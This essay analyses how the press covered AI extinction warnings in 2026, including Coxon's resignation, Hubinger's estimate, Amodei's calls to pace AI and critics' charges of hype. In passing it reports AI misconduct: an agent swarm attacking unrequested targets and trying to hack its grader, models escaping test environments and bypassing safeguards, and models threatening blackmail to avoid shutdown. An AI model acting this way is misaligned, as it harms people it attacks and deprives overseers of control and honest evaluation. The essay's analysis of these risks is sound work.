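On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and wrote that "the people building AI" earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, noted that Coxon had called the labs' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, not fake. Coxon thought that private companies should not be making this decision alone. He also wrote that preventing a global race "may require" costly steps, such as a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

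In the Associated Press story *‘Gambling with our lives’*, Huamani (2026) corrected one of Coxon's exaggerations. Coxon had spoken for "the people building AI", but Huamani wrote that "some" of them held this belief. Fortune ran the story under a headline about what Coxon had seen "in 3 years of working at the lab", but those three years covered both OpenAI and Anthropic. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026), he had moved to Anthropic only in July, so nearly everything he had seen was at OpenAI. Huamani also wrote that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported over 110 million views, which is a different measure because one person can view a post many times.

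Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on preventing misaligned AI) at Anthropic, replied to Coxon within hours. He agreed that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". In another post, he called the risk from present models "low" and said he was worried about superintelligence that might arise from recursive self-improvement.

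The accuracy of much of the reporting depended on the exact wording of these posts. Hubinger's "more than 10%" sets a lower limit, so it would fit an estimate of 11% or 60%. His "within the next decade" runs to September 2036, about six years later than Coxon's "end of the decade", and the two were easy to confuse. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) introduced Coxon, Hubinger and a third researcher, Samuel Marks, as warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade". That was right for Coxon and fairly close for Marks, who had written of "the next few years", but wrong for Hubinger's estimate. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), a column about whether to bother with a pension, combined Hubinger's percentage with Coxon's date and dropped the "more than". The line below the headline, a joke that relied on the wrong date,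 put the odds of humans still existing by 2030 at "almost 90 per cent".

Other changes went unnoticed because they were in paraphrases. TechSpot reported that Anthropic had no plan for what to do if AI started killing everyone, but Hubinger had meant a plan to prevent it. Even Stanciuc, who reminded readers that the figure was one person's estimate, turned "not clearly on track" into not being on a path at all. Briefly's *Shut It Down* (2026), from South Africa, wrongly called Hubinger a former employee, which obscures the risk he took by saying in public that his own employer had no plan.

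Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* has about as frightening a headline as any, but it is one of the more accurate reports. It attributes the estimate to one researcher, keeps the word "over" and gives the right period. It mentions the "low" risk from present models and Coxon's temporary ban, though it also dates his resignation thread to Sunday. The BBC's report, which Nairobi Law Monthly reprinted, mentions the "low" risk in its second sentence. So does the report by the Bahraini site GDN Online, which also points out that Hubinger had not explained how AI might wipe people out.

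Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) opened by saying that researchers had "shook the world" by acknowledging a "non-zero chance" of extinction within the decade. This made the estimate sound newer than it was. It also understated the risk they had described, since one in a million is also a non-zero chance. Axios' other article on the debate, published the same day, explained that Geoffrey Hinton had long put the chance at 10% to 20% and Musk at up to 20%. It also listed Amodei at 25%, but his figure was for things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction.

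Axios also tried to explain why such numbers sound so different inside a lab. There, 10% can be shorthand for great uncertainty about something unprecedented, whereas nobody would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. For example, a researcher who has no idea what will happen might give even odds to superintelligence arriving within ten years, to people losing control of it if it arrives, and to that loss of control killing everyone. Multiplying the three gives 12.5%. An aircraft engineer's 10% would come from tests and crash records. The plane comparison still partly holds, because not knowing whether a plane will crash is also a reason not to board it.

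Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week, said he expected people to lose control permanently if they built superintelligence "without more robust alignment". Unlike a bare percentage, this warning shows readers what would have to change, but the percentage spread more widely.

### Amodei's call to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models, which went further than the earlier request for an option to do so. He gave two reasons. First, AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, and so had been advancing much faster since about the summer. Second, in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificing themselves for the group and trying to hack the program that graded them. They did little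 damage, but he thought a more capable swarm that was just as misaligned could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could control the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He proposed three steps. First, each frontier lab would give a team of outside evaluators the same access as its employees, so that they could check whether the lab kept its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and he wanted governments to require it of the other labs. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support for this because some forms of cooperation are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones.

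Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting" training or technical progress. He explained that he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked for one, because models could not yet deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. Studying their misalignment then, he wrote, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believed that by 2026 there was plenty to study and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Altman and Musk publicly agreed with him almost immediately.

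BNN Bloomberg's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported the internet warning in one careful sentence that kept the word "might" and the condition that the danger would arise "unless" companies spent more time on safeguards. Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*, from the agency AFP, reported the request accurately. The line beneath its headline, "AI leaders warn rapid advances could let rogue agents seize the internet", was less accurate, because only Amodei had given that warning. Altman had agreed "that we need to pace the frontier", which does not commit him to any claim about botnets, and Musk's whole comment was "Dario is right".

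In the body of the story, AFP quoted Amodei on the swarm that attacked Hugging Face and then went straight to his worry about what "such a swarm" could do. It left out his sentence about a swarm with greater abilities, which was the swarm he meant by "such a swarm." AFP kept his remark about accelerating progress, so an attentive reader could still work out that he meant a future swarm.

AFP also wrote that the essay "echoed another call by Anthropic in early June to slow or suspend development", which matched Semafor's account of June. AFP reduced the July letter to an appeal for the US government to help "deliberately pace" AI development, without mentioning the tools. These errors are small, but together they presented two requests for the option of a slowdown, and then one for an actual slowdown, as three requests for a slowdown. This hid Amodei's change of mind over the summer.

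The table sets three of these stories against the four gaps between research and report.

| Gap | July letter, in 6abc | Hubinger's posts, in Fox LA | Amodei's essay, in Gulf News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Asks for tools to pace AI development | More than 10% within the next decade; present risk "low" | Slow down now; a swarm could take over the internet in 6–12 months |
| Headline | Employees "are calling for a slowdown" | "Over 10% chance" within the next decade | Amodei "calls for AI slowdown", Altman and Musk agree |
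| Article | Wrong in the first sentence, right in the second | Quotes the posts almost whole | Quotes the request, and the warning without one condition |
| Selection gap | Slight: Hassabis's plan gets one sentence | In the headline only, which omits the "low" risk | Slight: the global step nearly disappears |
| Certainty gap | No: "may need" survives in a quotation | No | Slight: "could" survives, the more capable swarm doesn't |
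| Attribution gap | Yes: a view some signers held goes to all | No | Yes: one man's warning goes to "AI leaders" |
| Remedy gap | Yes | No: Hubinger asked for nothing, and the article has Coxon's ban | No |

The certainty gap, which is the usual subject of complaints about AI coverage, is the smallest gap in these three stories. The journalists mostly kept "could" and "may", but they were less careful about who had said something and what that person wanted done. Three stories are too few to generalise from, and all of them were about short texts that a reporter could read in a few minutes.

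### What the columnists made of it

Dave Karpf, who often dissects the manifestos of technology executives, responded to Amodei in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). He agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, especially on the advice of the man who was winning the race and preparing to sell shares in his company. The objection is only partly fair to Amodei, whose essay calls for governments to impose its first step on every lab. It applies better to the news stories, which tended to focus on the agreement of three chief executives and said little about who would hold them to it.

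The Irish Times published three columns on the subject in four days, including the pension column. In another, *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, O'Connell (2026) made the charge, common that month, that apocalyptic talk helps the industry attract investment. Coxon had denied in advance that his warning was a "marketing stunt". In the third, *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, Linehan (2026) complained that press coverage of the debate "leaves us uncomfortably short on answers".

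The complaint seems right about those two weeks. Readers could easily find out what Hubinger had written, and the better reports also made clear what he had not written. It was much harder to learn how he had arrived at his number, what would make him change it, or why anyone should trust it over a lower one. The sources are partly to blame. Hubinger gave his estimate in one sentence, and Coxon did not reply when Huamani asked him for comment. In a note to readers about the three Anthropic researchers, Mike Allen and Jim VandeHei of Axios admitted that "these vague warnings are impossible to validate or appraise". But they thought it reckless to ignore the warnings, because the people giving them had seen models that the public had not.

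That argument is a reason to listen to the warnings, but it doesn't help anyone check them. In the same note, Axios also assured readers that "nobody is warning AI is an imminent high-level threat", a few paragraphs below Marks's remark that extinction could happen in the next few years. The two statements can both be true if the threat comes from models that nobody has built yet, but Axios didn't explain this.

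### An explosion that may not happen

On 28 September a group that included Hinton, one of Anthropic's co-founders and the top scientists at OpenAI and Microsoft published a white paper on what they called an "intelligence explosion". The paper adds figures to an argument I. J. Good made in 1965. The group estimates that once AI can do research as well as an expert, one developer could run an AI workforce equal to millions of top human researchers. In one of the paper's scenarios, a year's worth of advances takes weeks.

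They also listed reasons none of this may happen. Millions of artificial researchers would still have to share a limited supply of chips. Some parts of the work may be hard to automate, and the speed of the people doing them would then limit the rest. Each advance may be harder to find than the last. Large training runs also take a long time, no matter how capable the designer is. An AI workforce would mostly add faster thinking, which would not easily overcome the limited chip supply or the length of training runs.

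Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reported all of this for Axios, but put the prediction of an explosion well before the doubts about it, so a reader who stopped after the first few paragraphs would have seen only the prediction. Olson first wrote that, in the authors' view, models that can automate their own improvement "will create" an explosion, and later, under the label "Reality check", that the authors consider one "far from certain". They can hold both views only if their doubt is limited to whether such models will exist, but the list of obstacles goes further than that.

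The title that Axios gave the page for search engines and social media also changed the warning. In that title, the "window for action may close" if AI "begins improving itself", whereas in the sentence that Olson quotes, it may close once an intelligence explosion begins. According to the authors' own evidence, AI at Anthropic and OpenAI had already begun to do some of the research, so the title's wording would mean that the window might already be closing.

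Olson reported the remedies better. The article includes everything the authors wanted, though the headline mentions none of it. They wanted mandatory incident reporting, independent evaluators, safety requirements for testing powerful systems, and ways to pause certain kinds of AI work.

### Rules, in October and November

By October the requests sounded more like calls for ordinary regulation. One of the "godfathers of AI" argued in the Financial Times that governments should treat AI as they treat "other critical technologies", among them medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. Rao (2026), *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future*, mentioned regulation in the headline, but the phrase "dystopian future" does not fit the comparison with aviation well. Rao's summary identified the author only by the nickname. A surname would have been more informative, because Hinton,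 Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun all share the nickname and disagree about the danger.

In November, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which lists five elements that he thinks any effective bill on frontier AI needs. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to testing and audits, and accept evaluators inside the company. The fourth element is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next one. The fifth is pacing the frontier as a whole, and the government would have the power to block training that it judged too risky. Journalists could finally use a number to explain what "pace" meant.

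The outline also covers what a bill should leave in place. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quoted Amodei as wanting any federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further in most areas. A company that complied with the law would still be liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz agreed with both points, but thought Anthropic was racing towards superintelligence while setting an example of safety that fell well short of what was needed.

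Amodei still opposed a ban, and even the kind of pause that the Future of Life Institute had proposed in 2023. In the same essay he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believed that authoritarian states must not develop it first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

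## The view that the danger is close and the press understates it

Dario Amodei wants a speed limit on AI because he thinks people can build it safely. Geoffrey Hinton thinks nobody knows yet whether they can, and that it would be foolish to build machines smarter than people until somebody knows. *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* (Wood, 2026) relays a September radio interview in which Hinton said most experts expect such machines within a decade. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell share much of Hinton's worry, while Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are far more certain of disaster than he is. A few journalists who treat AI as a possible emergency think most of their colleagues have not taken it seriously.

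### From fast progress to rules

The argument starts with how fast AI is developing. In April 2025 Hinton said that AI had developed even faster than he had expected, and gave agents as an example (Nolan, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*). By October 2026 he was telling The Guardian that people were "creating alien beings" and had only a couple of years to adapt (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*).

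Nobody has a reliable method for making a very capable system do what people want. Hinton illustrated this to The Atlantic with an AI system told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system would conclude that the best way is to get rid of people, while a really smart one would realise that whoever set the task wanted a better world for people to live in. But a system can understand what people want without caring about it. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, quotes Hinton as saying that at present the systems' main concern is "to achieve whatever goal you give them". Control helps with almost any goal, so a system much smarter than people would often take control from them "because that's the way to get stuff done".

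Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that sufficiently smart AIs will develop goals that conflict with ours, and that in a conflict with a superintelligence "the contest wouldn't even be close". Hinton is less certain of a bad outcome, and thinks a more intelligent system might be safer if its main concern were human well-being. Bengio makes the more cautious claim that the conditions for loss of control occurred together in the summer of 2026.

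The third step in the argument is competition, which explains why the companies won't solve the problem by themselves. Hinton told Fortune in March that they were looking at short-term profits and giving little thought to where the technology ends up (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*). More than 1,100 of the companies' own staff signed a letter in July saying that no company or country would slow down alone, which is better evidence than Hinton's opinion of the companies' motives.

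Hinton concludes from these steps that even a modest chance of disaster justifies rules now. He told The Guardian that nobody would board a bus if they heard it had a 10% chance of crashing. Governments usually regulate after accidents, as they did with aircraft and medicines, but Hinton thinks there would be no second chance if a machine took control. He wants independent evaluators to test models, much as American regulators check the safety of drugs, and he compares regulation to a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes. In October he and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in calling for a global body to record failures and write rules for containing AI models capable of hacking.

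The bus and steering wheel analogies don't fit together well, because a person who refuses to board a bus has no use for a better steering wheel. Hinton can hold both views if the bus stands for superintelligence, which he would not build yet, and the steering wheel for existing systems. Russell has moved towards opposing superintelligence. In 2014 he complained of too little research, and by 2025 he had signed a call to prohibit it.

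### A 5% risk, worked through

The bus example is an informal version of expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. Hinton estimates a 10% to 20% chance that AI kills everyone over the coming decades. At half his lower figure, 5%, and with about 8 billion people alive, the expected loss is 400 million lives. This is an average over possible futures, and in 19 out of 20 of them nobody dies this way.

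Now suppose that a law on safety testing removes a tenth of the risk, so that it falls to 4.5%. The law saves 40 million lives in expectation. Suppose also that it delays new medicines, and that 10 million people die who would otherwise have lived. Someone who counts only lives should still want the law. In general, a rule passes this test when

p × r × N > C

where p is the probability of the disaster, r is the share of that risk which the rule removes, N is the number of people who would die, and C is the number of lives the rule costs.

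| Risk without the rule (p) | Share of it removed (r) | Expected lives saved | Worth a cost of 10 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 40 million | Yes |
| 1% | 10% | 8 million | No |
| 5% | 1% | 4 million | No |
| 20% | 0% | 0 | No |
| 5% | −10% | −40 million | No, it adds to the deaths |

Most of the public argument is about p, but r matters more. Unlike p, r can be negative, because a rule can do harm, for instance by slowing careful developers until careless ones overtake them. Even a very high estimate of the danger cannot justify a rule that does nothing to reduce it. This makes the third step of Hinton's argument, that competition discourages caution, more important than it first seems. If competition did not have this effect, the labs would take the same precautions without a law, and the law would not reduce the risk any further.

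The sum includes only people alive today. Some people who worry about extinction also count everyone who might ever be born, which makes N so large that a one-in-a-billion risk would justify almost any rule. The sum would then be no help in choosing between rules, so the argument is more persuasive without future people.

### Are the probabilities only guesses?

Jensen Huang of the chipmaker NVIDIA said of Hinton in September that "all of his predictions have been wrong", and that his estimate of 10% to 20% was "not grounded on science". Hinton largely accepts the second criticism. He told the radio interviewer that experts were going by instinct, and that an honest estimate would be somewhere well above 1% and well below 99%.

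A guess that vague can still be enough for a decision. In the example, the law breaks even at a risk of 1.25%, so a legislator does not need to know whether the true figure is 5% or 50%. But if the law caused twice as many deaths, it would break even at 2.5%, and it is hard to say whether "well above one per cent" is higher than that. The guesses support measures with small downsides, such as outside testing, much more strongly than measures with large ones.

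The probability of disaster needed to justify a ban depends on whether the ban would hold. A ban that led to 100 million deaths by delaying cures, but removed nine-tenths of the risk, would break even at a probability of about 1.4%. Amodei mainly disputes how much risk a ban would remove and how much harm it would do, since he considers stopping neither feasible nor desirable. Yudkowsky and Soares hardly need this calculation, because they think disaster is nearly certain if anyone builds superintelligence with today's methods. Their case for a ban is simpler than Hinton's case for rules, but it relies on a much stronger claim.

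Rejecting the argument on the basis of p alone requires putting p close to zero. Huang does so, but only for the years to 2030. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) reports that he put the risk of AI ending the world by then at zero, which is also a guess. He considers predictions of destruction within a few years irresponsible, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*. His position responds to Jacob Coxon, who had written of the end of the decade, but not to Hinton, whose estimate covers decades. Only weeks earlier, Huang had also said that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control, so he and Hinton may disagree less about what to do than about whether the labs have control now.

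### No disaster has happened yet

Nobody has died because an AI system seized control, so a sceptic can reasonably ask why anyone should expect that to happen. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, for Axios, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models acted in ways that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Some models had bypassed safeguards or escaped closed test environments, and others had tried and failed. The incidents happened in internal testing and in the real world.

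The number sounds worse than it is. Most of the incidents are not known to have caused real-world harm, and some came from tests in which the companies were trying to make the models misbehave. The companies also run hundreds of thousands of tests or more. If a model misbehaved in 4% of 500,000 tests, there would be 20,000 incidents to look into. Without a comparable count for earlier models, the total cannot show whether the problem is getting worse.

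The incidents are good evidence for the second step of the argument, that developers lack a reliable method of control. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until it was confident it had additional safeguards, which suggests it thought the existing ones were insufficient. The incidents are weaker evidence that such failures will grow into a catastrophe. According to Mills, some people at OpenAI regard the Hugging Face breach as a one-off, and security researchers agree that simple fixes would prevent parts of it. Other executives and safety researchers doubt that companies can anticipate every route a capable model might find.

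Hinton's evidence varies in quality. He told the radio interviewer that models had threatened to blackmail people who were going to turn them off. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, in Techdirt's *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, points out that Anthropic's researchers pressured the model heavily in their blackmail test and tried hundreds of prompts before getting that result. The Hugging Face breach is stronger evidence, because nobody had asked the agents to attack the company.

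The lack of a disaster so far is weak evidence about machines that don't exist yet. But people who make this argument should be able to say what would change their minds. A series of more capable models that misbehave less often under equally hard tests, with outsiders checking the results, could be one such finding.

### What these people hold against the press

Shakeel Hashim edits Transformer, a newsletter based on the view that there is a "non-negligible chance" AI will soon reshape society, though it says it doesn't know how likely this is. In *The media reckons with AGI*, an essay for Nieman Lab's predictions for 2025, he complains that most journalists respond to talk of AGI with "an eyeroll and a scoff" and treat it as science fiction or a marketing stunt. He wants newsrooms to spend more on the subject and ask what a world with AGI should look like. He also works for Tarbell, which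 funds AI reporting, so he has an interest in newsrooms taking his advice.

Even journalists who take the danger seriously bring up films or religion when they cover it. When Columbia Journalism Review interviewed John Mecklin of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2023, its reporter mentioned Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, and asked for his favourite film about the end of the world. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?*, a review of the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, begins by comparing the world of AI to "an arcane religion". People who warn of the danger also use the language of science fiction. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the book's middle section tells "a specific sci-fi story" about how disaster might happen, though with caveats, and Hinton chose the words "alien beings". Hinton responds that a few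 years ago people dismissed rogue agents that talk to each other as science fiction, and that "it's all happened".

October's headlines readily support the complaint about quarrels. Hinton's interview with The Guardian led to Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* (2026) and IBTimes UK's *Geoffrey Hinton Says Trump Knows 'Almost Nothing' About AI* (2026). Three weeks earlier, the headline of Scribner's *Enough predictions* (2026) reported that Huang "unloads on AI doomsday fears". Constantin also led with Hinton's answer to Huang, but described the scientists' letter in the second paragraph. Hinton did call the president a felon, so editors had reason to report it. Still, someone who saw only these headlines would learn whom he dislikes but not what he wants governments to do.

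Fortune (2026) responded to Coxon's resignation with a line from *The Real Housewives of Salt Lake City*, demanding receipts and screenshots. The joke makes the warning look like gossip, but the request for evidence was fair because Coxon had given no specific example of executives ignoring a sign that they were losing control.

Another complaint is that coverage fades. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* recalls the alarm of 2023 and continues, "And then: we moved on." People began using AI for work, school and planning children's birthday parties. The complaint fits the years after the pause letter better than 2026, when Hinton was still giving interviews about the danger two months after Coxon resigned. In November he warned of an AI "Chernobyl" in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, an interview with Kennedy (2026), who called Anthropic's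 head "Doomer Dario".

Hinton looks beyond the press to explain why people aren't more frightened. In *Living with Alien Beings*, the summary of a talk at MIT, he criticizes "the crazy idea that LLMs are just stochastic parrots", the view that language models string likely words together without understanding them. If he is right, more coverage would not help much unless it also changed what people think language models are.

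### Is it like climate change?

Hashim's most serious charge is false balance, in which journalists give two sides equal weight although the evidence strongly favours one. He begins with James Hansen, the NASA scientist who told the US Senate in 1988 that people were changing the climate. For decades afterwards, Hashim writes, journalists "peddled both-sidesism", and the public and politicians took the matter less seriously than they should have. *Balance as Bias* (2004), by Maxwell and Jules Boykoff, examined articles on global warming from four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002, and found that just over half gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing to it and the view that natural variation explained it.

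The Boykoffs could call those articles biased because climate scientists had reached a consensus to compare them with. No such consensus exists on when AGI will arrive or how likely it is to kill everyone. Mecklin, whose magazine covers both subjects, told Columbia Journalism Review that scientists and policy experts had "significant differences of opinion" about whether AGI would happen at all. Climate scientists also had a temperature record, while nobody can measure the frequency of an event that has never occurred. Oil companies had an obvious commercial reason to play down warming, but in AI a chip seller dismisses the danger and the head of a frontier lab proclaims it, so reporters can't judge whom to trust by looking at who profits.

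Hashim's comparison with Hansen holds in one respect. When Hansen testified, the UN's climate panel was two years away from its first report, and journalists who waited for a settled consensus would have missed an early warning that proved right. But Hashim chose the example knowing that Hansen was right, and early warnings that proved wrong are harder to remember. He also concedes that the people who expect AGI soon "could be wrong".

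Weiss-Blatt makes the opposite charge of false balance. She thinks the 2026 documentary *The AI Doc* gave people who warn about AI too much authority by putting Yudkowsky beside the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. Charlie Warzel, a technology writer at The Atlantic, argues in Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening* that a "healthy press" should spend less time on the future and concentrate on what AI can do now. But AI can already break out of its makers' test environments. It would be false balance to give equal room to the claim that developers already have reliable control, given what OpenAI has disclosed. A story could fairly give Hinton and Huang equal room on the odds of extinction, because neither can show where his number comes from.

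## The view that the warnings serve AI companies and hide present harms

Timnit Gebru, the founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, thinks extinction warnings benefit the companies that give them. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accused Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei of "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should be discussing "faulty, unreliable systems". Other critics made similar accusations that autumn, often several at once. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026), the technology journalist Karl Bode wrote that doomsday talk helps companies overstate what their software can do, prepares the way for protectionist laws, distances executives from their bad choices, and distracts the public from less fantastical horrors.

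These accusations need different kinds of evidence. Motives matter to the accusation that a company is seeking publicity or a law that hampers its rivals. But a warning can distract people or shift blame even if the person giving it is sincere.

### The people AI is already hurting

The case for putting present harms first is partly moral. In *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, Belshaw quotes Whittaker, who runs the messaging app Signal, on the people AI systems already threaten or harm, including low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people. Whittaker argues that waiting for a danger that also threatens "the most privileged person in the entire world" implies that harm to everyone else doesn't matter until then. This is a good argument against waiting but a weaker one against working on both problems, since an AI that killed everyone would also kill the people already being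 harmed.

There is also a practical case for focusing on present harms, which have victims who can sue and companies that a court can punish. Bode links to a report on a lawsuit alleging that an AI tool with a 90% error rate forced elderly patients out of rehabilitation and nursing homes. A judge can find out whether that is true but can't examine a superintelligence that nobody has built. In *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender want research and policy to keep the focus on not using the technology to hurt people. Hanna is research director at Gebru's institute, and Bender is the linguist who objected to the 2023 extinction statement.

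In Duran (2026), *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, Gebru adds the environmental harm from data centres, which she considers largely unnecessary. Bode's *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (2026) describes a more basic problem, that America's public interest regulators "no longer function". If he is right, a new law on frontier models would depend on agencies that can't enforce existing laws.

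In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept, Lennard (2026) argued that talk of existential risk is "a highly convenient way" to avoid known harms. She found the timing suspicious because the executives called for a slowdown just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and New York was banning AI from classrooms. But she thought speculating about what the executives really believed was a waste of time. Her argument is harder to refute than Bode's because it doesn't require anyone to be lying.

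Bode weakens his case by misdescribing the warning. He writes that Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, is mainly worried that software has already "gone sentient" and is considering killing everyone. Coxon had written that AI models "will soon be superhuman systems", a forecast that doesn't mention sentience.

### Criti-hype

Critics of the warnings often call them "criti-hype", meaning criticism of a technology that accepts, and so spreads, its makers' inflated claims about its power. For example, a columnist who writes that AI tutors will make every teacher redundant within five years is telling readers that the tutors work, even if the columnist detests the company that sells them. Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the word in an online essay, "You're Doing It Wrong: Notes on Criticism and Technology Hype".

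Vinsel used "criti-hype" to describe critics who had been taken in by a sales pitch, but by 2026 people were also using the word for the companies making the pitch. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the British campaign Pull the Plug, defines it as "the use of hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech" and applies it to executives. Jones also blames journalists for repeating round numbers such as 10% and seldom asking for evidence.

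Calling a warning criti-hype assumes that its claims are inflated, which is the point in dispute. Settling it requires checking what the technology can do. Jones goes too far in saying there is no evidence of recursive self-improvement, because AI had already begun to do some of the research at Anthropic and OpenAI, though this is far from a runaway process. Jones does accept that AI that builds bioweapons or attacks infrastructure would be a serious danger, and worries that people who have heard too many exaggerated warnings will ignore a sound one.

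### Does fear sell AI?

Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* describes the warnings as advertising: "The paranoia is the marketing." In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Michael Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, reasons that companies with enormous valuations need to be selling enormously powerful technology, and nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation. "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails," he writes. He thinks the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends it, and he allows that the risks may be real. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, says more bluntly that stories about rogue agents win press coverage and impress potential investors.

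Serazio's own research suggests that AI companies don't use fear to sell their products. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. The commercials offered help with book clubs, children's fan letters and eulogies.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic were considering trillion-dollar share offerings that autumn. The timing suggests the warnings may have been aimed at investors, but it is weak evidence, because researchers and executives had given similar warnings in 2015 and 2023, when neither company was about to go public. A company that plans to sell shares also has a legal reason to talk about dangers, because shareholders can sue if it hides risks it knows about. Lennard notes that AI stocks fell during the September scare, but that doesn't settle the matter, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was listed and share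 prices fall for many reasons.

The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, tested the theory on the rest of the industry two years after ChatGPT came out. If talk of extinction were good for business, the richest technology companies should have talked about it often. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were then technology firms, but Musk was the only current head of a big technology firm who had said explicitly that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Nvidia's value had grown from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion while its chief executive, Jensen Huang, compared AI to a microwave oven. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook had reportedly invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think technology companies would do harm.

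This is strong evidence against an industry-wide plot. It is less useful for judging OpenAI or Anthropic, because Nvidia already had customers and profits, while a young lab had to persuade investors to pay for something that didn't exist yet. A warning about AI's power can therefore serve as an advertisement, as Serazio says, but nobody has shown that people give the warnings for that reason.

### What the speakers had to gain or lose

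Altman's record can support either reading. In February 2015, nearly a year before OpenAI was formally founded, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He had no AI company to advertise then. He became more optimistic as OpenAI grew, and in November 2023 he said, "I actually don’t think we’re all going to go extinct." A cynic would say that he used the fear to attract money and talent, then dropped it when regulation became a possibility. Or he may have changed his mind after seeing how the models behaved. The worry is much older than his company. In 1960, Norbert Wiener published his warning about machines too fast to interrupt.

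Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* reports that Coxon left Anthropic before any of his shares vested. He therefore gave up more than most, and a higher price for the company would not make him richer. Bode points out that he had already made "a small fortune", which may explain how he could afford to resign but doesn't give him a reason to invent the danger. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). If so, it was a bad deal for Coxon, who could have received his shares by resigning later.

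Coxon said that executives who try to sound sensible in the press express fear in private. His former colleague Samuel Marks wrote that, in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", Axios reported. An employee of a leading AI company told The Obsolete Newsletter much the same about a year before its article. But all these accounts come from inside the industry, and outsiders can't check private conversations.

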